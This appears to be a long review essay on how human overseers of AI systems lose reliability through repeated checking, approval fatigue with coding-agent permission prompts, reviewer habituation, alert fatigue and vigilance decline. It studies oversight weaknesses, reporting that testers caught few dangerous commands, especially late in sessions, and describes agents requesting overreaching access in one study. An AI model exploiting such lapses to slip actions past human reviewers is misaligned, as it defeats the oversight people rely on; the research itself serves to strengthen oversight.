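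A reviewer who can't check again may still act on doubt by changing the verdict. People seem to differ in how much doubt it takes for them to do this. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* describes a study by Ben Shachar and colleagues in which people with strong and weak obsessive-compulsive tendencies were equally confident in their answers to general-knowledge questions, but those with strong tendencies were more reluctant to report their answers. Similarly, an overseer might refuse to approve anything they are not nearly certain about. This would lower their criterion for rejecting outputs, which could be better or worse depending on how much harm a missed flaw would do.

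So the evidence supports the last premise only if "worse decisions" is changed to "different decisions". The main reason to expect worse ones is that Baptista and colleagues found that people with a general distrust of their own thinking matched their checking less closely to the difficulty of the task. But that finding came from 28 people judging moving dots.

### Rereading one report five times

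An analyst who reads an AI-written market report five times before sending it to a client is re-checking in the strict sense. Five checks were also enough to produce memory distrust in the laboratory, where Coles and colleagues found that it began after two to five checks of a real stove.

Some memory distrust seems likely here. By the fifth reading, the analyst may no longer be sure whether they compared the revenue table with the company's accounts on the second pass or the third, or only meant to. But they still have the report open, and most of their confidence in it comes from what they read there.

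*Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* lists three experiments by Dar (2004) in which repeated checking lowered people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions. Of the laboratory results, this is the closest to the analyst's work, and much closer than the results on checking stoves. But the experiments were small, and between a third and a half of the participants had OCD, so they are weak evidence of how an ordinary analyst would react.

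Unlike the stove volunteers, the analyst also has the problem of knowing when to stop checking. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Feigh on the difference between making something and verifying it. People generally know when a thing they are making is good enough, but someone verifying a draft doesn't know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like. A sixth reading of a report might find an error, whereas a sixth look at a stove ring adds nothing because a ring that is off stays off.

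This means that lingering doubt can be correct. Imagine that 40% of such reports contain a serious error, and that one reading catches the error half the time. The analyst reads the report five times and finds nothing. If each reading is a fresh chance to catch the error, the probability that one remains is

(0.4 × 0.5⁵) / (0.4 × 0.5⁵ + 0.6) ≈ 2%.

But the same person tends to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where an error that survives the first reading will survive all of them, the probability is

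(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%.

An analyst who feels 75% sure after five readings might therefore be distrustful or perfectly calibrated, depending on how much the readings overlap, and nobody could tell which from the feeling alone. The stove result is some evidence about the analyst's memory of the individual readings, but very weak evidence about how much they should trust the report.

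### Approving 200 different code changes in a day

The developer in this case is doing serial checking. Each change is new, and the developer decides on each while looking at it.

If the stove result carries over to code review, a developer asked which file a change touched, with the screen hidden, should be less sure of the answer after the two-hundredth approval than after the first, even when the answer is right. In the laboratory, people who had spent the practice trials on light bulbs kept their confidence when they went back to the stove, so a developer who had spent the day on a mixture of tasks should lose less confidence than one who had looked at 200 small edits to configuration files.

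Even if this loss of confidence is real, it has no obvious way to affect the quality of the review. The developer has already given the verdict by the time anyone asks about it, and the next verdict depends on the next change.

When reviewers are asked about a change from earlier in the day, their accuracy and confidence should both be low because two hundred similar items interfere with one another in memory, which is ordinary forgetting. The better-documented danger in a long run of approvals is that people stop reading the requests and catch fewer bad ones, even if they feel confident.

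### Wondering whether a certain log was reviewed

An overseer who reads activity logs from sixty AI agents during a shift might later wonder whether they looked at the payments agent's log.

The stove result should apply here, because the overseer doubts a past check and has repeated the same routine on very similar material all day. Reopening the payments log does not show whether they read it, since the log looks the same either way. If the software keeps no record of who opened what, the overseer has only their memory, which is probably short on detail. After a day of near-identical logs, they should feel less sure than after a day of varied work, and some of that extra doubt would be undeserved.

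Even this case differs from the experiment. The stove volunteers always knew that they had checked and had to recall which rings, whereas the overseer is trying to remember, hours later, whether they checked at all. Repetition could make them doubt that they read a log they did read, or feel sure that they read one they missed. If they read 59 of the 60 logs, for example, their memories of those 59 might easily produce a convincing picture of having read the sixtieth too.

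The practical harm also looks modest, because an overseer with a few minutes to spare can read the log again. The harm becomes serious if the doubt spreads to many logs, or if the overseer has no time to reread and has to guess when signing the shift report.

### When repetition makes people surer

The argument so far assumes that repetition lowers confidence if it does anything. Some kinds of repetition raise it.

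Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, showed 56 people a film of a staged assault and interviewed them immediately afterwards. The participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Over the next two weeks, half of them wrote down everything they remembered on four occasions, and the others were not asked to. Everyone then repeated the interview.

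In the group that had practised recalling the film, average confidence in wrong statements rose by about 6.5 points. Confidence in correct statements rose by only half a point, which could easily be chance. In the other group, neither figure changed significantly. People were still more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (about 86% against 72% over the whole experiment), but repetition narrowed the gap. The effect is small. People may also have made different wrong statements at each interview, so the averages don't directly show that anyone grew more confident in a particular mistake.

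Gustafsson and colleagues start from the idea that people can't directly sense how strong a memory is, so they judge it by how easily it comes to mind. Correct memories usually come easily from the start, so practice can't make them much easier to recall. People hesitate over wrong memories at first, but stop hesitating as they rehearse them.

Prior exposure can have a similar effect on claims that people only read. In an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, which Gustafsson and colleagues describe, people saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions before they saw the questions. They later gave those answers faster and with more confidence, whether the answers were right or wrong. This result is closely related to the illusory truth effect, the tendency of repeated statements to seem truer, but Kelley and Lindsay measured confidence in answers rather than belief in whole statements.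 Giele also found that repeating the steps towards an imagined catastrophe made it more credible. Something similar may happen in the workplace. Pendse and colleagues cite reports that some content moderators came to hold the fringe views they had to read repeatedly.

These results are compatible with the stove experiments. In both, people seem to judge a memory by how it feels, and repetition changes that feeling in opposite directions depending on what they repeat. Recalling one film five times makes one set of answers come to mind more easily, while checking a stove twenty times creates twenty similar memories that are easy to confuse.

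How repetition affects overseers' confidence depends on whether they are repeating an act or going back over a conclusion. A reviewer who explains the same verdict to a manager, a client and two colleagues is rehearsing it, and will probably become surer of it, perhaps especially if it is wrong. But performing forty similar checks leaves the reviewer with many similar memories, and probably less sure of any one of them.

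The analyst rereading the market report is both checking it repeatedly and seeing the same claims repeatedly. If a false growth figure appears in the summary, the main text and a table, the analyst will see it fifteen times in five readings. By the end, the figure may feel obviously right, while the analyst remembers checking it against the accounts less clearly and trusts that memory less. This is worse than doubt alone, because an analyst who feels sure of the figure has less reason to go back to the accounts.

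### The "brain fry" survey

The nearest evidence outside the laboratory of overseers second-guessing themselves comes from a survey of 1,488 full-time US office workers at large companies. Julie Bedard of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and five co-authors published the study in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, and BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* summarises it.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, which is the study's definition of "brain fry". According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*, these people scored 33% higher than other workers on decision fatigue, 11% higher on how often they made minor errors and 39% higher on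 how often they made major ones. These percentages compare questionnaire scores, not counts of actual mistakes.

Oversight stood out among the ways of using AI for the strain it put on workers. Those whose tools needed close monitoring reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

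Some of the personal accounts sound a lot like doubt. After a long session reworking ideas with an AI tool, a finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense and had to return to it the next day. Landymore, in *AI Use at Work Is Causing “Brain Fry,” Researchers Find*, quotes a senior engineering manager who switched back and forth between two tools, "double-checking every little thing", until their head felt cluttered.

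The details of these cases don't fit the stove effect very well. The finance director doubted the work itself, not the memory of having checked it. The manager was switching between different tasks, which is nearly the opposite of repeating one. Checking a stove becomes automatic with practice and takes less attention, but workers who did a lot of oversight reported more effort. Bedard's explanation, in an interview with Rogelberg (2026) in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, was that people faced too many decisions arriving too fast, which describes overload.

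The cross-sectional survey also cannot show that oversight caused the fatigue, or that the fatigue caused the errors, because the researchers questioned each person only once and could not see which came first. Managers may give the heaviest oversight duties to people who already have too much to do. Search Engine Journal reports that employees who felt their organisation valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores, more than double the difference associated with oversight. If badly run companies also assign more monitoring work, some of the apparent effect of oversight could come from poor management.

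The answers are also all self-reported, which creates two problems. First, the question about brain fry asked people what had caused their fatigue as well as whether they had felt it. Somebody exhausted by a new baby and a difficult project might or might not blame the chatbot. Second, people can report only the errors they notice. A worker who double-checks everything will find more of their own mistakes than a careless colleague, so they may report more errors while sending out better work.

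(BCG also advises companies on AI projects, as The Decoder points out, though it is not obvious which result would have suited it best.)

The survey is decent evidence that a minority of AI users feel mentally exhausted and that many of them link it to supervising the tools. To establish cause, researchers would have to randomly assign similar workers to more or less checking and then count errors independently. They would also have to ask about memory to measure memory distrust, since the survey's reported measures cover only fatigue, overload and mistakes.

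### Strain among red-teamers

Red-teamers have attracted more concern than most overseers because their work exposes them to disturbing material. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that there is little empirical work on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and their essay reports no new data.

They and Pendse and colleagues draw many of their conclusions from the experience of content moderators, who review harmful posts for social media companies. Moderators have reported intrusive thoughts, depression and post-traumatic stress that can continue long after the work ends. Both research teams infer that red-teamers face similar risks because they also see harmful material repeatedly. They suspect that red-teaming may be harder in one respect, because red-teamers have to play the abuser instead of only reading what someone else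 wrote, as moderators do.

Pendse and colleagues support this last point with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge, however, that the red-teamers in an early Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

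The inference seems reasonable, but the amount of exposure differs. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 61% of the 67 respondents spent 30 to 40 hours a week on this kind of content, while the nine red-teamers among them spent a median of 15. Four of the nine also moderated content and labelled data, so it is hard to say which of their jobs caused any strain they felt.

Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who spent more hours with the material tended to sleep worse, though the average sleep rating was between fair and good and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who were better at getting a model to misbehave could feel worse about themselves for it. One red-teamer preferred to work from a ready-made list of prompts because someone else had come up with the nasty ideas.

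Two findings come close to the subject of judgment. One interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud [their] judgment", but this is one person's impression. The survey questions on the effects of the work covered sleep, nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts, and did not test how well anyone judged content. Two survey respondents often went back over past choices outside working hours, with intrusive thoughts and guilt. Their guilt doesn't show the kind of doubt that sends an OCD patient back to check the stove, because a person can feel guilty about a decision they remember perfectly well.

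Kim and colleagues studied 20 people who had attended regional universities in South Korea, which many Koreans look down on. They measured participants before and after 45 minutes of trying to make chatbots insult people like themselves. Distress rose by about 1.1 standard deviations and negative feelings by about 1.0. Afterward, participants also thought others saw their group less favorably. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly, although a study of 20 people could miss a moderate change.

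Self-esteem is also a poor measure of the kinds of confidence at issue, since people can like themselves and still doubt whether they tested a model properly. Participants rated their own performance at 6.5 out of 10 on average, but only once, at the end, so it is unclear whether their confidence in it had changed. Judging from the interviews, it may have risen. Several early attempts failed, people improved after their first success, and one participant described getting the hang of it along the way.

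The study also didn't measure how accurate the participants' judgments were. They made 82 attacks and judged the results themselves, rating 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to call. The 63% success rate is therefore the share of attacks that participants thought had produced something harmful. The study also had no comparison group doing some other repetitive task, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of reading insults about oneself.

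None of these four works on red-teaming measured whether repeated testing changes how well people remember their tests, how much they trust that memory, or how accurately they judge a model's answers. They document distress, which is a good reason to look after red-teamers but doesn't show whether their judgment has changed.

Memory distrust in overseers would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could ask one group of developers to approve thirty similar requests from a coding agent, and another group to spend the same time on an unrelated review task. Both groups would then approve a request like those the first group had seen. With the screen hidden, everyone would say which file the request concerned, whether they had opened the file, and how sure they were. Researchers would check the answers against the software's records.

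The researchers could then let people reopen the request, and include seeded errors, which are known flaws placed among the real items. If the developers who had repeated the routine were less sure but no less accurate, memory distrust would have reached AI oversight. To see if it mattered, the researchers could check whether those developers reopened the request and whether they caught more of the seeded errors when they did.

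## Habituation: approving without looking

A developer who has stopped reading permission prompts is not really checking what they approve, and may feel no doubt at all. This problem is called approval fatigue, although it need not involve being tired. People who distrust their memory have the opposite problem, because they have checked something and doubt it afterwards.

### How it differs from doubt and from tiredness

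Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus through repetition, as when someone who lives beside a railway stops noticing the trains. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it as an automatic comparison by the brain. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. If the next warning looks similar, they pay less attention to it and rely on the model instead. Their response recovers at least partly after a rest, and can also recover when something visibly new appears.

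Approval fatigue is habituation to permission requests, which leads people to approve them with little or no reading. Because habituation is involuntary and can occur without awareness, Vance and colleagues argue that asking people about it is of little use. They also distinguish it from habit, a learned action triggered by a cue. A developer may have both problems, reading a permission prompt less carefully because of habituation and pressing the approve button out of habit.

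Approval fatigue can look like memory distrust if a researcher asks about memory later. Suppose two developers both say they aren't sure they read request number 140, but one read it carefully and the other clicked without reading. Only the second developer's doubt is warranted, and it would have been better to feel it sooner. Some people do notice this fatigue in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

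Tiredness should weaken a person's response to everything, whereas habituation weakens it only to what is familiar. To separate the two, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day's images included repeated security warnings and 20 pictures of ordinary software that the participants had never seen, which served as a baseline for tiredness. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight.

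Habituation can also start early. In a related brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a dramatic drop in visual processing the second time people saw a warning.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test of approval fatigue in people supervising an AI agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

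The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for such testers is probably between 12% and 16%. They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. The fall looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the position of the command. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

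A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 80% of testers work slowly, catch 20% of dangerous commands and never reach 50 prompts. The other 20% click quickly and catch 5% of dangerous commands at any point in the session. A command that appears early will meet a mixture of both groups, who together catch

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%.

If the dangerous command appears late, only the fast clickers will see it, and they catch 5%. This reproduces Anthropic's two figures exactly, even though nobody in the example has become less careful. Some real decline seems more likely than none, given what happens with security warnings, but the experiment can't show how large it was. To measure it, the experimenters would have to give everyone the same number of prompts and randomize the position of the dangerous one.

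Even a real decline could have come from tiredness, because people who have seen more prompts have usually worked for longer. Showing the testers a different kind of prompt at the end of the session would have helped distinguish tiredness from habituation. If they had read that prompt carefully, tiredness would be a poor explanation.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or response criterion. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session, when their catch rate was 17%, their sensitivity (d′) would be 0.93. The table shows two ways their catch rate could then have fallen to 5%.

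| | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused (imagined) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Late, stricter criterion | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late, lower sensitivity | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |

We would expect the last row if many testers had stopped reading, which is what people usually mean by approval fatigue. But the published figures fit both late rows.

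The setting probably affected the results too. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Developers might take more care with a project they have spent months on. But people also tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, so it isn't obvious which way the results are skewed. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most human approvals in its product with its classifier, and a low human score helped that argument. That doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment with different commands.

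### Why fresh reviewers miss so much

The low early catch rate is more worrying than the decline. If testers had caught 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and missed 874 instead of 910. So the decline over the session accounts for only about 4% of the misses, even if all of it was habituation. The decline matters much more in long sessions, where the catch rate was less than a third of the early one, but a mandatory break every 50 prompts would leave most of the problem in place.

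The testers may already have been habituated when the study began. Professional testers may have clicked through thousands of similar boxes, and the brain-imaging results suggest that attention drops after a single repetition. If so, the early figure already includes a lot of habituation, and the experiment understates its effect. Separating this from other causes would require participants who had never used a coding agent.

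Another possibility is that people read the prompts but don't understand them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even a well-rested developer who reads the request carefully can't tell whether it is safe. This explanation fits Anthropic's experiment less well, because the company describes the commands it used as clearly dangerous, though the danger may have been less clear to someone in the middle of another task than to the person who chose the commands. Dangerous commands were also rare, which may have made them harder to notice.

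People also approve questionable actions in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. According to Salerno and colleagues, the study had 113 participants, who explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Approval fatigue had little time to develop over 18 actions, but some participants may have been happy to let the agent see the bank account because it was imaginary and held none of their real information.

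This design has two advantages over Anthropic's. It includes both necessary and overreaching actions, so researchers can count false alarms as well as catches. It also presents the actions in two different orders, so the overreaching ones don't cluster at the end, when people have seen the most prompts.

### What approval rates add

Outside the experiment, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier article. The rise might mean that more people approve by reflex, but it might equally mean that the agent now makes fewer unreasonable requests or that a different mix of people uses it.

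The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of them, which suggests that they can still object to a different kind of request, since general tiredness or indifference would presumably affect both plans and permission prompts. However, a plan gives a reader many things to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a better version, while most permission prompts contain nothing worth refusing. Even users who read every word would probably reject plans far more often than prompts, so the gap can't be used to measure inattention.

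Many users also turn off some prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

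Someone who turns prompts off has made a decision, often for a reason they can state, which is different from habituation. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The two problems may still be connected, because a person who has stopped reading the prompts loses little by turning them off. The difference matters when something strange comes up, since a habituated user might still notice it in the prompt, while a user in bypass mode never sees it.

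Developers say they check risky requests more carefully, but they may not do so in practice. In the same survey, 76.6% said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they did, approval fatigue would do little harm, because they would skim the safe requests and read the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers, however, approved 86% of the dangerous requests. The testers were different people from those surveyed, though people also tend to overstate their own care in surveys. Even a careful person can only give a deletion extra attention if they notice that it is one.

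### Evidence on repetition from security warnings

Research on computer security warnings fills some of the gaps in Anthropic's experiment. Vance and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The figure in Anthropic's study was similar, at 13.6%, but the tasks differ too much for the similarity to mean anything.

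In a second experiment (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the box at one of four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change by a factor of three. The experimenters set the amount of repetition, so fast clickers could not end up in the high-repetition group just by being fast. That makes this experiment better evidence than Anthropic's that repetition itself does damage.

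Both of those experiments packed many exposures into a short time. To test a more natural pace, Vance and colleagues had students install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. The students used an app store they believed had no connection to the researchers. Before starting, they passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as permission to delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw just under five permission warnings a day on average.

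Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%, but it fell only to 76% among those whose warnings changed in appearance. Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each additional warning reduced the odds of a refusal by about 2.7%. Over 71 warnings, the number the average student saw, that lowers the predicted refusal rate from 89% to 54%.

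Forgetting the rules doesn't explain this. In a survey at the end, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, against 2.0 for the safe ones.

But they may have learned that nothing bad happened when they broke the rules. The instructions had warned that risky apps could harm their phones, and that recommending too many could cost them course credit. After a week without consequences, a student might reasonably conclude that the threat was empty. Refusing an app also meant spending time finding another. A student who broke the rules for these reasons would be making a considered judgment rather than showing habituation.

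The effect of rest counts somewhat against this explanation. After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high as without one. Someone who has decided that the warnings are empty has no obvious reason to become more careful after a break, whereas habituation should partly wear off. But the estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky warnings, so this experiment can't separate sensitivity from criterion either.

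### Code reviewers over seven months

Reviewing finished code takes more thought than answering a prompt, but some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient here too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents on public projects during 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, 11,429 in all, which avoids comparing different people.

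The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About 52% of reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

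Besides growing workload, Yu and colleagues consider two main explanations. Reviewers may have habituated, or they may have learned from experience that the agents' code was usually good. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. They argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have approved more code while inspecting it just as closely.

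This argument isn't convincing. Reviewers often comment to ask for corrections, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read as closely as before. All four of the main agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. But a person's fortieth review always comes after their tenth, so experience and date are hard to separate.

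The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it is a poor measure of reading time. Whatever caused the shift, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes even in the last tenth of their reviews, while Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts.

### Repeated alerts in clinics

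Doctors have been clicking through computer alerts for much longer than developers have. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, which the doctor can accept or override. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, reports that doctors override more than 90% of drug-allergy alerts in current systems. It cites a study of two large medical centres in which the share rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

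Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was desensitisation, essentially habituation, and the other was overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort, much of it useless. The data covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013, with about 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and 326,000 drug alerts.

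Clinicians paid less attention to each reminder when they received more of them. For every additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one, so two more would roughly halve acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

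This looks like a dose-response relationship for habituation, but Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign of habituation when they tested for it more directly. If clinicians habituate to a new reminder, they should accept it often at first and less often as the months pass. Only one of the six new reminders they tracked followed that pattern. It was a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, and acceptance may have fallen because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

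This was not a strong test, because the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before any of the new ones appeared. But in an earlier study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

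Ignoring a repeated alert can also be the right decision. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders when they had overridden the first one, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. A patient who refused a vaccine in March will often refuse it again in May, and the doctor already knows this. The study did not assess which overrides were appropriate.

Bad timing can have the same effect as repetition. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they open a patient's chart "with a very specific goal", so an alert about something else is not a priority at that moment. A developer who is trying to fix a bug when a permission prompt appears is in much the same position, even on the first day of using the agent.

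The clinical evidence therefore supports the claim that people pay less attention to each request when they get more of them, but it is mixed on whether repetition over time is the reason. If overload is the main cause, redesigning the alerts won't help much, and removing the useless ones would be better.

### Annotators who drift

People who label data for AI systems can also stop thinking about each item, even though they don't approve or refuse anything. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches over about two months.

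Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means that any two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and about 68% at the end.

The students' runs of identical labels also got longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear increase in two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling, which would be close to approval fatigue.

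Longer runs could also come from a change in how students applied the labels. If tweets came in random order and the students used each label as often as it appears in the final dataset, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets. A student who started calling 60% of tweets neutral would average about 1.8, even while reading every tweet. This change in their criterion for "neutral" would be a problem for the data even without inattention. Labelling speed doesn't suggest that students stopped paying attention either, because they labelled tweets they agreed on about as fast as those they disagreed on.

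The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out, partly because the students had tests and end-of-semester work. The labelling software hid the students' answers from one another, but three students at one university working on the same tweet in the same minute could have talked about it. If they did, the early agreement was too high to be a fair baseline, and some of the decline would have come from the students starting to work separately.

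The study measured agreement, runs and timing in three people, without an independent record of the right answers. Fatigue is one of several proposed explanations.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who compare AI answers for training may, under prolonged strain, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The cause they propose is distress rather than repetition. They collected no data from raters, and the evidence they cite on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation.

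Their useful contribution is an argument about averaging. Suppose that strained raters make 20% of the comparisons, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by

0.20 × 15 = 3 percentage points,

for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because the errors all point the same way. A model trained on these preferences could learn to favour comforting answers, and further training could strengthen the tendency. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers only for illustration, and nobody has yet measured them.

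The same arithmetic would apply to habituated raters, but the result would depend on how they chose answers once they stopped reading. Clicking at random would mostly add noise, which a larger dataset can average out, whereas always picking the longer answer would teach the model that longer answers are better.

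## Loss of vigilance and the effect of rare errors

Each tester in Anthropic's approval study was shown only one dangerous command per session. Habituation is one reason a tester might have missed it. Research on people who watch radar screens or search X-rays suggests two more: people become less likely to detect a target the longer they watch, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

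### What declines during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and responded whenever it jumped two steps at once. After the first half hour, they missed more of the jumps. Psychologists call this decline in detection during a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decrement, but urging people to concentrate made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's experiments.

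Some researchers think that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. If so, observers should get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, and their sensitivity (d′) should fall. Others think the task is so dull that the mind wanders. An observer whose mind has wandered misses even obvious signals, but sees as well as ever the rest of the time. A third possibility is that observers see just as well throughout but become more reluctant to report a signal, which means their response criterion has become stricter. They tend to expect too many signals at first, and may want more evidence before reporting one as they learn how few there are.

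We can't settle this from hit and false-alarm rates alone, because they are only two numbers and at least four things could have changed: sensitivity, the criterion, how often attention lapses, and how people guess when it does. False alarms are also rare in most of these tasks. If an observer makes one false alarm in the first ten minutes, the count can fall by only one, so a stricter criterion shows up almost entirely as missed signals and looks like a loss of sensitivity.

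Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues that demonstrates the problem. People watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For another, they also included some animals without four legs, which tempted people into enough false alarms to count. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers analysed every word. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, they found that people had adopted a stricter criterion for responding but had not lost sensitivity.

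A better method is to vary how obvious the signal is. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) showed 356 people pairs of small marks and asked them to report the occasional pair that was unusually far apart. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the distance between the marks gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't attending misses even the widest gaps. The researchers found strong evidence of a stricter criterion and more lapses, and strong evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though they had chosen a fast pace and noisy images to make such a loss more likely.

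The question is still unsettled. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* found some evidence for all three changes in 99 people. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* still reports a large fall in d′ over 18 minutes. But it calculates d′ from hit and false-alarm rates, so lapses could account for some of the fall, just as a reviewer who leaves items unread will have a lower d′ even if their skill hasn't changed.

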